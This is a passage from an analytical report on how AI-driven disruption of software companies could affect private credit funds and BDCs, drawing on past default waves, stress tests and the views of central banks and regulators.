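|---|---|---|---|---|---|
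| Size of the debt | 7% of large shared bank loans (2002) | 19% of high-yield bonds, 12% of large shared bank loans (2016) | About 5% of leveraged loans | About $19 billion at two publishers | 12–13% of the leveraged loan index, 21–29% of private credit |
| Time from shock to peak defaults | About 2.5 years | 2 to 2.5 years | Five years or more | About 2.5 years after Idearc's spin-off | Not yet known |
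| Highest default rate | 12.8% for high-yield bonds in all industries | 19.7% for energy, 32.1% for producers | Nearly 20% of loans | Both publishers defaulted | 0.6% in Fitch's private credit data |
| Recovery | 17.6% on bonds | 21% on all debt, 6% on high-yield bonds | Often full for first claims, under 25% for unsecured debt | About 78% on secured loans, 5% on unsecured bonds | Too few defaults to say |
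| Main lenders | Bondholders, US and foreign banks | Bondholders and banks | Loan funds, CLOs and banks | Loan investors and bondholders | Private debt funds, BDCs and CLOs |
| Effect on other lending | Fewer new bonds, partly because of recession | Exposed banks cut business loans and mortgages | No clear effect before the pandemic | Hard to separate from the 2008 crisis | Some funds are lending less |

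*The oil and gas recoveries cover producers that filed for bankruptcy in 2015.*

### Why subprime mortgages caused a crisis

US subprime mortgages, which went to borrowers with poor credit records, totaled roughly $1.3 trillion in 2007, about the size of US private credit today. Losses on subprime mortgages led to a crisis mainly because of how their holders had financed them.

By 2007, banks had set up vehicles that bought mortgage securities with money borrowed for a few weeks at a time. A vehicle with $100 million of securities might owe $100 million due within a month. If lenders began to doubt the securities, they could refuse to renew their loans, and the vehicle would have to find the whole $100 million even if no homeowner had missed a payment. It could sell the securities, which would push down their price, or ask its bank for the money, which would leave the bank with less to lend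 to others. In the last five months of 2007, the market for this kind of short-term borrowing shrank by about a third.

Large investment banks also relied on short-term borrowing. Some had about $30 of assets for every dollar of equity, so a fall of little more than 3 percent in the value of their assets would wipe out their equity. The average perpetual BDC has 90 cents of debt per dollar of equity and could lose 53 percent of its assets before its equity was gone. Nobody knew which banks held the worst securities, so lenders pulled back from all of them. As Bidder and colleagues recount, companies then had more trouble getting loans and cut back their operations.

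Corporate loans went bad largely because of the crisis. About 15 percent of leveraged loans defaulted between 2008 and 2010, according to Fitch figures in SFNet.

Private credit funds mostly borrow for years rather than weeks, and investors in most of them cannot withdraw. Losses on software loans would be more likely to spread the way mortgage losses did if the funds came to rely on short-term credit, or if insurers with short-term debts held many of the loans.

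### How BDCs fared in 2008

Allied Capital and American Capital, the two big BDCs that broke their debt limits during the crisis, repaid their banks in full but largely stopped making new investments. Ares Capital bought Allied in 2010 and American Capital in 2017. Shareholders bore the losses, and companies that had relied on the two BDCs had to look for other lenders while banks were also cutting credit.

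A BDC could then borrow no more than its equity, so a fund with $100 million of equity and $90 million of debt would have broken the limit after losing just over 5 percent of its assets. Under the present limit of twice equity, the same fund could lose 29 percent. Moderate losses are therefore less likely to force funds to stop borrowing, but funds that borrow more under the higher limit have less equity to protect their banks from losses.

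Both companies also owned more shares and junior debt than a typical BDC does now, so today's BDCs should lose less in a similar recession. But both were listed, so the 2008 crisis did not test how non-traded BDCs would cope with heavy loan losses and withdrawals at the same time.

### Where software loans are different

If software defaults took as long to peak as defaults in telecoms and energy did, they would peak around 2028, two to two and a half years after the sell-off of early 2026. A large share of software loans also comes due in 2028 and 2029. But an oil producer's income drops as soon as the oil price does, while multi-year contracts can protect a software company's revenue for some time. The slower decline of retail may be a better guide for software companies whose products are hard to replace.

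Earlier cases suggest that software companies' shortage of hard assets matters less than it seems. Telecoms companies had plenty of hard assets, but their bondholders recovered far less than R.H. Donnelley's secured lenders, whose claim was mostly on customer relationships. A lender's priority for repayment and the cash the business can still produce seem to matter more. Eric Rosenthal of KBRA told Advisor Perspectives that, in direct lending, recoveries worry him more than default rates. Because private credit funds often hold all of a company's debt, they have fewer junior creditors to absorb losses first.

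Most telecoms and energy bonds paid fixed interest, while software loans have floating rates. Floating rates could help borrowers in a recession, when central banks usually cut rates. A cut of 2 percentage points would save the hypothetical company with $360 million of debt $7.2 million a year. But AI could hurt software companies while the rest of the economy is doing well, when rates might stay the same or rise.

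Investors could see telecoms and energy losses in bond prices within days. Private lenders value their software loans quarterly, so losses can stay hidden for longer, and individual investors in semi-liquid funds have a reason to withdraw their money before the manager records them.

Companies outside software may also find it harder to change lenders than companies did in the oil slump. During the slump, a company with several banks could turn to one with fewer oil loans, but most small private credit borrowers have used only private lenders, many of which own the same software loans. If software loans make up 21 to 29 percent of a BDC's assets and it has 90 cents of debt per dollar of equity, they equal roughly 40 to 55 percent of its equity. That is more than twice the banks' average exposure to oil and gas relative to their capital.

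### How much a few cases can tell us

These episodes show that very high default rates in one large industry do not always lead to a financial crisis, and that income that renews every year does not make a heavily indebted company safe. But four or five cases are too few to estimate how likely a crisis is. They also overlap with other events, including the recession of 2001, the 2008 crisis and the pandemic, so each industry's own troubles explain only part of the outcome.

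The choice of cases also makes disruption look more dangerous than it is, because industries whose lenders feared large losses but got their money back are rarely included. In March 2020, the average leveraged loan traded at 81.5 cents on the dollar, a lower price than software loans had in early 2026. That September, Fitch forecast that 8 to 9 percent of leveraged loans would default in 2021. By April 2021, after large-scale support from governments and central banks, it had cut the forecast to 2.5 percent. Such a rescue is less likely if only software companies are in trouble.

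Economists could measure the effect of the oil slump on other borrowers because some banks had many oil loans and others had few. That comparison will be harder for software, because the larger BDCs often lend to the same companies.

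## What do stress tests and financial authorities conclude?

Past industries offer only a rough guide to software, so banks, economists and central banks have also tried to estimate the possible damage directly. Some forecast how many borrowers will default. Others run stress tests, which also model how lenders would react to the losses.

### How high could defaults go?

On February 2, 2026, UBS strategists wrote that the default rate in US private credit could reach 13 percent if AI caused "aggressive" disruption among borrowers, according to Bloomberg's *Private Credit Defaults Would Hit 13% in UBS Worst Case for AI* (2026). Their worst case was 8 percent for leveraged loans and 4 percent for high-yield bonds. By the end of the month they had raised the private credit figure to 15 percent (Bloomberg's *UBS Now Sees Private Credit Defaults Reaching 15% in Worst Case*, 2026). Judging by the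 earlier estimates, the new figures for leveraged loans and high-yield bonds were 10 and 6 percent. The strategists put actual private credit defaults at 3 to 5 percent. They wrote that there was now "a clearer catalyst", meaning rapid and severe AI disruption (Financial Planning's *Private credit fears deepen with UBS warning of 15% defaults*).

UBS seems to have combined average default rates in US credit with those from past default waves in badly exposed industries, according to Asia Asset Management's *Crisis looming over private credit?*. The result is therefore an analogy with earlier episodes rather than a count of weak borrowers.

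UBS also estimated that 35 percent of BDC portfolios faced disruption from AI. If the other 65 percent of loans defaulted at a rate of 4 percent, about 30 percent of the exposed loans would have to default for the total to reach 13 percent, and 35 percent for it to reach 15. The default rate for oil and gas producers peaked at 32.1 percent in 2016, but UBS's worst case requires rates about that high across a third of private credit. If AI hurt only software companies, and they owed a quarter of the debt, 40 percent of their loans would have to default for the total to reach 13 percent.

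At that rate, lenders would lose about $73 billion on $1.4 trillion of US private credit, assuming they lost 40 percent on each defaulted loan. A perpetual BDC with 90 cents of debt per dollar of equity would lose about 10 percent of its NAV.

Forecasts of what will probably happen are lower. Morgan Stanley's analysts expected defaults in direct lending to reach 8 percent because of software companies' high debt, low interest coverage and approaching maturities, though they told clients in March that AI had not yet affected borrowers in a "material way", according to Bloomberg Government. KBRA forecast that about 3.5 percent of borrowers would be in default at the end of 2026. J.P. Morgan Asset Management projected 4.5 percent for leveraged loans in 2027. In its base case, UBS expected private credit defaults to rise from about 4.4 percent to between 9 and 10 percent by the end of 2026, according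 to Investing.com's *Will private credit infect public markets?*. UBS did not consider the market a systemic risk in that case.

These forecasts probably differ partly because they use different definitions, as published default rates do. Fitch's broad measure had already reached 6.3 percent in August, and software contributed almost nothing to it.

UBS's wealth management arm was calmer than its strategists. In May, Cherif, Zuidweg and colleagues (2026) kept a neutral view of direct lending in *Should investors worry about private credit?* They wrote that limits on withdrawals do not necessarily reflect the quality of a fund's loans. Both views can be right, because a worst case shows how bad things could get, while an investment recommendation depends on how likely that is.

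### A stress test of BDCs

A default rate alone does not show whether funds could repay their banks or keep lending. Chernenko and Scharfstein's model, updated in July 2026, tests both by simulating a crisis like that of 2008. It covers 104 BDCs, which held 91 percent of the sector's assets at the end of 2024.

In the model, the annual default rate peaks at 16.6 percent, the average of the 2009 rates for companies rated B and for those rated lower. The yields investors demand on the loans rise by 10 percentage points, so the loans lose value even if borrowers keep paying. Lenders recover 60 percent of each defaulted loan after six quarters. Investors in perpetual BDCs withdraw 5 percent of NAV every quarter for a year.

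Some industries suffer more than others. The economists used Moody's data going back to 1970 to calculate how strongly each industry's default rate has moved with the overall rate, which they call its default beta:

industry default rate = default beta × overall default rate + random shock

In an industry with a beta of 2, defaults have typically risen by 2 percentage points when the overall default rate rose by 1. The beta also determines how much the yield on each industry's loans rises in the model.

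In the model, a fund collects interest and loan repayments each quarter. It then pays dividends, cashes out departing investors and repays any of its own debt that falls due. If the money coming in doesn't cover these payments, the fund uses its cash, then draws on its bank credit lines, and finally sells loans. It also sells loans whenever its debt exceeds the legal cap. The economists ran the model 1,000 times with different random shocks to see how widely the results varied.

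The median fund's debt rises from about 1 times its equity to 1.9 times within three quarters, close to the cap, and 56 of the 104 funds hit their cap at some point. After a year, the median fund has lost 55 percent of its equity. It is still down 31 percent after two years, although loan values have begun to recover.

The effect on borrowers depends on how much the funds pull back from lending. The economists measure this by adding up the loans the funds sell, the cash they use to repay their own debt, and the repayments from borrowers that they put toward that debt instead of new loans.

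| Assumption | Perpetual BDCs | Term BDCs | Listed BDCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 13.2% | 10.3% | 18.0% |
| Borrowers draw half of their unused credit | 20.8% | 14.1% | 25.3% |
| Funds record only half of the rise in yields | 8.6% | 7.3% | 10.3% |
| Funds cannot sell loans and banks wait | 5.9% | 8.9% | 10.1% |

*Total retreat over two years, as a share of initial assets. Term BDCs have a fixed life and do not offer regular withdrawals.*

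In the main version, BDCs' combined retreat equals 14.4 percent of their assets. If they behaved the same way with the $569 billion of assets they held at the end of 2025, the retreat would total about $82 billion, including about $47 billion of loan sales.

Chernenko and Scharfstein think term BDCs are the best guide to private debt funds, which have a similar structure. Private debt funds might do even better, because the median fund in Berg and Lee's data has hardly any debt.

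Banks lose nothing in the model, even if funds cannot sell loans. In that scenario, 57 percent of listed BDCs and 45 percent of perpetual ones are in breach of their bank agreements at the worst point. The banks charge these funds 2 percentage points more interest and wait, and the funds eventually repay. This result depends on the generous assumption that funds above the legal cap can keep borrowing to replace debt that falls due. In practice, the law would forbid them to take on new debt.

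A fund's initial debt affected how far it retreated more than its choice of borrowers did. The most indebted tenth of funds retreated by 34 percent of assets, and the least indebted tenth by 5 percent. Differences in initial debt explained more than half of the variation in retreat between funds.

The exact figures are less certain than the overall pattern. An earlier version of the paper, *Private Credit and Financial Stability* (Chernenko and Scharfstein, 2025), found that the median fund retreated by 9.6 percent, compared with 13.7 percent in the new version. Both versions use data from the end of 2024, so the increase comes from changes to the model and the sample. Neither version includes the further price falls that could result if many funds sold loans at once.

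### The Bank of England's exercise

The Bank of England is running a broader test that includes banks, insurers and pension funds as well as private credit funds. Its list of participants has 46 entries: 17 managers of private equity and private credit funds, six other asset managers, 11 banks and 12 institutional investors. The Bank says these private fund managers account for around half of private credit lending to companies, both in the UK and worldwide.

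The exercise has two rounds. In the first, selected firms work out how the scenario would affect their portfolios and how they would respond. The Bank then combines their answers and tells them how others plan to act, and in the second round they can change their plans. A bank might intend to keep a fund's credit line open but reconsider when it learns that the fund's investors plan to withdraw their money. Chernenko and Scharfstein's model cannot capture such reactions, because its funds and banks follow fixed rules. The Bank wants to know whether the firms' combined actions would cut off finance to British companies, and it does not grade individual firms.

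The scenario lasts five years and begins with a geopolitical shock that disrupts trade and raises energy prices. UK output falls by 4 percent and British share prices by 35 percent. Inflation peaks at 7 percent, so the Bank of England raises its interest rate to 7 percent despite the recession. Companies with low credit ratings pay about 18 percent to borrow in sterling. Some investors ask to withdraw more from semi-liquid funds than the limits allow, and a large life insurer outside the UK suffers heavy losses on private investments.

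In the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026), technology is among the worst-hit industries. Its revenue falls by 20 percent and its share prices halve, the same as for industrial and real estate companies. One reason is that investors expect AI to disrupt software companies with weak competitive advantages. But expensive energy and a shortage of components also slow the development of AI. The scenario therefore includes the fear of AI disruption, but revenue falls mainly because of the recession and the disruption to trade.

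Suppose the invented software company with $360 million of debt faced lower revenue and higher interest rates together. A 20 percent fall in revenue would cut its EBITDA from $60 million to $27 million, and a rise in its benchmark rate to 7 percent would increase its annual interest from $32.4 million to $43.2 million. Its interest coverage would then be 0.6, compared with 1.4 if only rates rose and 0.8 if only revenue fell. The company would probably default in this scenario, but its default would be little evidence of how much damage AI can do by itself.

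The Bank planned to publish an update during 2026 and a final report in early 2027.

### Why a recession test answers only part of the question

Chernenko and Scharfstein's stress test does not include an AI shock. The technology industry's default beta is 0.89, so its default rate peaks at about 14.8 percent, below the overall rate of 16.6 percent. In the model, software companies are slightly safer than the average borrower because technology companies were slightly safer in past downturns.

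Past data can miss a new technology completely. Advertising, printing and publishing has the highest beta, at 3.59. That group would include the directory publishers and newspapers that failed in 2008 and 2009. An estimate of the same beta made in 2005 would probably have been much lower.

Most funds would still survive a shock confined to software more easily than a repeat of 2008. If the return investors demand rises from 10 to 20 percent, as the economists assume, a four-year loan that pays 10 percent interest loses about 26 percent of its value. A fund with $200 million of loans and $100 million of debt would lose $13 million if a quarter of its loans were to software companies and only those lost value. Its ratio of debt to equity would rise from 1 to 1.15. With 60 percent of its loans in software, the fund would lose $31 million and the ratio would reach 1.45. Both ratios are under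 the legal cap, although the second is above the range that most BDCs aim for. Withdrawals would push both higher.

If only software companies were in trouble, lenders with few software loans would also have fewer losses than in a recession, when most funds and banks take losses together. They could still finance sound companies in other industries or buy loans from struggling funds.

But an AI shock could last longer than a recession. In Chernenko and Scharfstein's model, yields start to fall after a year and loans regain much of their value, so banks that wait get all their money back. A software company that has lost its customers to AI may never recover, so a bank that waited could see its collateral keep shrinking. The model also assumes the same 60 percent recovery in every industry, but some private lenders expect much less for software products that AI can replace.

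Interest rates could also matter. Chernenko and Scharfstein assume that the benchmark rate drops to 0.5 percent, as it might in a deep recession. When they kept rates high instead, funds retreated slightly less because they earned more on their loans. But they held the default rate constant in that version, and acknowledge that higher rates could cause more borrowers to default.

A useful stress test of AI disruption would let software revenue fall permanently while the rest of the economy kept growing, and would vary the losses by how easily AI could replace each product. Authorities could then repeat the test with a recession added to see how much worse the results would be.

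### How the official verdicts compare

BIS economists, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have not called software loans an immediate threat to the financial system, but they each worry about different effects of AI.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Main concerns about AI or private credit | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | May | Withdrawals from private credit funds | Risks limited and manageable |
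| BIS economists | July | AI reduces software companies' revenue, and many BDCs share the same borrowers | No imminent stress, but hidden weaknesses |
| Federal Reserve | November | High share prices, cyberattacks and complex finance for AI | Banks resilient, funding risks moderate |
| Bank of England | November | Complex AI finance that links markets, and cyberattacks | UK system resilient, but several risks could strike together |

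Avalos and colleagues address software displacement most directly. They conclude that BDCs' low debt and secured loans may limit the damage, and that trouble would probably spread through the parts of private credit that outsiders cannot see. Recent bankruptcies and alleged frauds also made them doubt how carefully some lenders had checked their borrowers. The paper gives the economists' own views, not an official BIS position.

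The IMF found in April that non-traded BDCs' ability to cope with withdrawals depends heavily on how severe the shock is. The Financial Stability Board stressed in its May report that private credit is untested at its present size.

The Federal Reserve regularly asks market participants and others which risks worry them most. Their concern about AI grew during the year, but not mainly because of software loans. More of them mentioned private credit and AI in the spring than in the previous survey, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*. The share naming AI then rose from 50 percent to 87 percent in the autumn survey, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. Respondents mentioned cyberattacks, complex financing and the possibility that slower growth in AI profits would cause a broad fall in share prices.

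The 87 percent figure is poor evidence that market participants fear losses on software loans. A slowdown in AI profits is almost the opposite of the danger to software lenders. If customers found AI less useful than they had hoped, AI companies' profits would disappoint, but many software companies would keep their subscribers.

Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook said on October 1 that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). She added that authorities needed more information about the market. According to Yicai, the November report found that BDC prices had fallen but continued to rate funding risks as moderate.

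Three days after that report, Fed Governor Michael Barr discussed AI in a speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026). He warned that trading firms relying on AI models could all buy or sell at once, and that banks may be unable to tell whether a customer has authorized an AI agent to act, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). He also said complex financing could make it harder for investors to know who would bear losses on AI investments, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Neither account of the speech mentions loans to software companies.

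By November, European authorities had also shifted their emphasis to AI finance. The ECB emphasized how AI's need for outside finance was linking markets. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said it made trouble in one area more likely to spread. It still counted private credit among the weak points that could amplify a shock. The Bank had named the disruption of software companies in its June scenario, so its later emphasis on AI finance does not mean it had overlooked that risk.

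Timing explains part of the difference between the conclusions. The BIS economists began by asking about software loans, a question that had become pressing after the sell-off in February. By the autumn, borrowing to build data centers was growing so fast that the Federal Reserve thought the investment boom could soon exceed the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

The authorities also have different jobs and data. BIS researchers can study one group of loans in detail, while the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England have to compare every serious threat to their financial systems. Avalos and colleagues had data on which BDCs had lent to software companies, but only up to the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve's survey is more recent, but it records respondents' concerns and doesn't estimate their potential losses.

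Matvos and colleagues and the Bank of England may also disagree about what makes a loss systemic. Matvos and colleagues compare private credit funds with traditional banks and find the funds unlikely to pose similar risks, since their own investors absorb most losses. The Bank asks whether British companies could still get finance. If private lenders stopped lending to thousands of sound companies while every bank stayed solvent, Matvos and colleagues' conclusion would still hold, but the Bank would see a serious problem.

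### The industry's reply

MFA, a trade body for hedge funds and private credit managers, argues in *Private credit does not pose material financial stability risks* that private credit makes banks safer because the funds take the first losses. It also disputes that the industry is opaque, saying that funds already report a lot of data to regulators.

The evidence for the first claim is strong. *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, 2024) measures BDCs' capital the way regulators measure banks' capital, as a share of risk-weighted assets. The median ratio was 36 percent, and 48 percent for term BDCs. A bank with either ratio would be very well capitalized.

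The Federal Reserve's 2025 stress tests support the same conclusion. In one scenario, private credit and other nonbank lenders suffered credit and liquidity shocks, and banks' capital stayed well above the required minimum, according to MFA's *2025 Fed stress test*. The scenario measured the effect on banks, so it did not show whether those lenders' borrowers could find new loans, and it came before the software sell-off.

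The funds' capital protects banks better than it protects borrowers. A BDC at the legal cap on debt still has $150 of assets for every $100 it owes, so its lenders are in little danger. But the cap may force it to stop lending or sell loans, which can make it harder for a borrower such as a machinery maker to renew a loan.

Supporters of private credit also point out that most of the loans are senior, though seniority helps less if one fund holds all of a company's debt.

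Short maturities also protect a fund, as long as other lenders are willing to refinance its loans. A fund that is repaid within a few years can move out of software without selling anything, but most software borrowers can repay only by finding a new lender. The loans in Chernenko and Scharfstein's sample had a median of about four years left, and Avalos and colleagues found that BDCs' software loans do not fall due sooner than their other loans.

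MFA's point about data is partly right. BDCs publish every loan, and other private funds report to regulators confidentially. Yet even Berg and Lee, at the US Treasury, could estimate private debt funds' borrowing only within a wide range. Despite these reports, regulators may still be unable to match a fund's debts with its lenders or its loans with those of other funds.

### What authorities are doing about it

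Most official action so far aims to collect better information. The Federal Reserve is adding private credit to its record of who owes what to whom, and US banks now report their loans to nonbank lenders in more detail. The Bank of England gathered data from fund managers before it designed its scenario. ECB economists have called for a common international definition of private credit.

These steps would show how much money moves between banks, funds and investors, but not necessarily which funds have lent to the same software company. To show that, private debt funds would have to report each loan with a standard code for the borrower. A supervisor could then see, for example, that 12 funds had lent to one company, and that some valued the loan at 95 cents on the dollar while others valued it at 70. The supervisor could question the funds with the highest valuations before their investors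 did.

The valuation of private assets is hard to regulate. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed firms' valuation practices and found many examples of good practice, such as the use of outside advisers, but also that valuations can require a lot of judgment, according to the Bank of England. Faster markdowns would be fairer to investors because they would stop those who leave from taking more than their share. But they would also bring funds closer to their debt limits and could force them to cut lending sooner. In Chernenko and Scharfstein's model, listed BDCs cut back by 18 percent of assets when they record the full rise in yields and by only 10 percent when they record half of it. Funds could avoid some of this trade-off by borrowing less in good times.

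Rules on fund liquidity could reduce the need to sell loans. At the end of 2024, the median perpetual BDC held 3.2 percent of its assets in cash, almost the same as the median term BDC, which does not face regular withdrawals. The perpetual BDC's debt was 43 percent of its assets, so paying out the capped 5 percent of NAV in a quarter would take about 2.9 percent of its assets, and its cash would last little more than one quarter. It would need about 10.6 percent of its assets in cash to cover a full year of capped withdrawals. If cash earned 5 percentage points less than loans, holding the extra cash would cost investors about 0.65 percent of NAV a year. Some investors would probably accept that in return for easier withdrawals, and others could choose a fund with a longer lock-up.

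Authorities can influence the funds most directly through bank regulation, because banks supply so much of the funds' debt. In June, Barr argued that strong bank capital and supervision help contain risks from nonbank lenders, and warned that looser rules could produce a credit "sugar high" (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). Higher capital requirements could make bank credit more expensive for the funds, which would encourage them to borrow less.

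Capital also affects whether banks can wait for repayment after a shock. A bank that is short of capital may demand its money back from a fund and force it to sell loans. In Chernenko and Scharfstein's model, perpetual BDCs pull back by only 5.9 percent of assets if they don't sell loans and their banks wait, less than half as much as in the main version. Supervisors would have to judge when waiting made sense, because a bank that gave more time to a fund with many loans to failing software companies might only be postponing its own loss.
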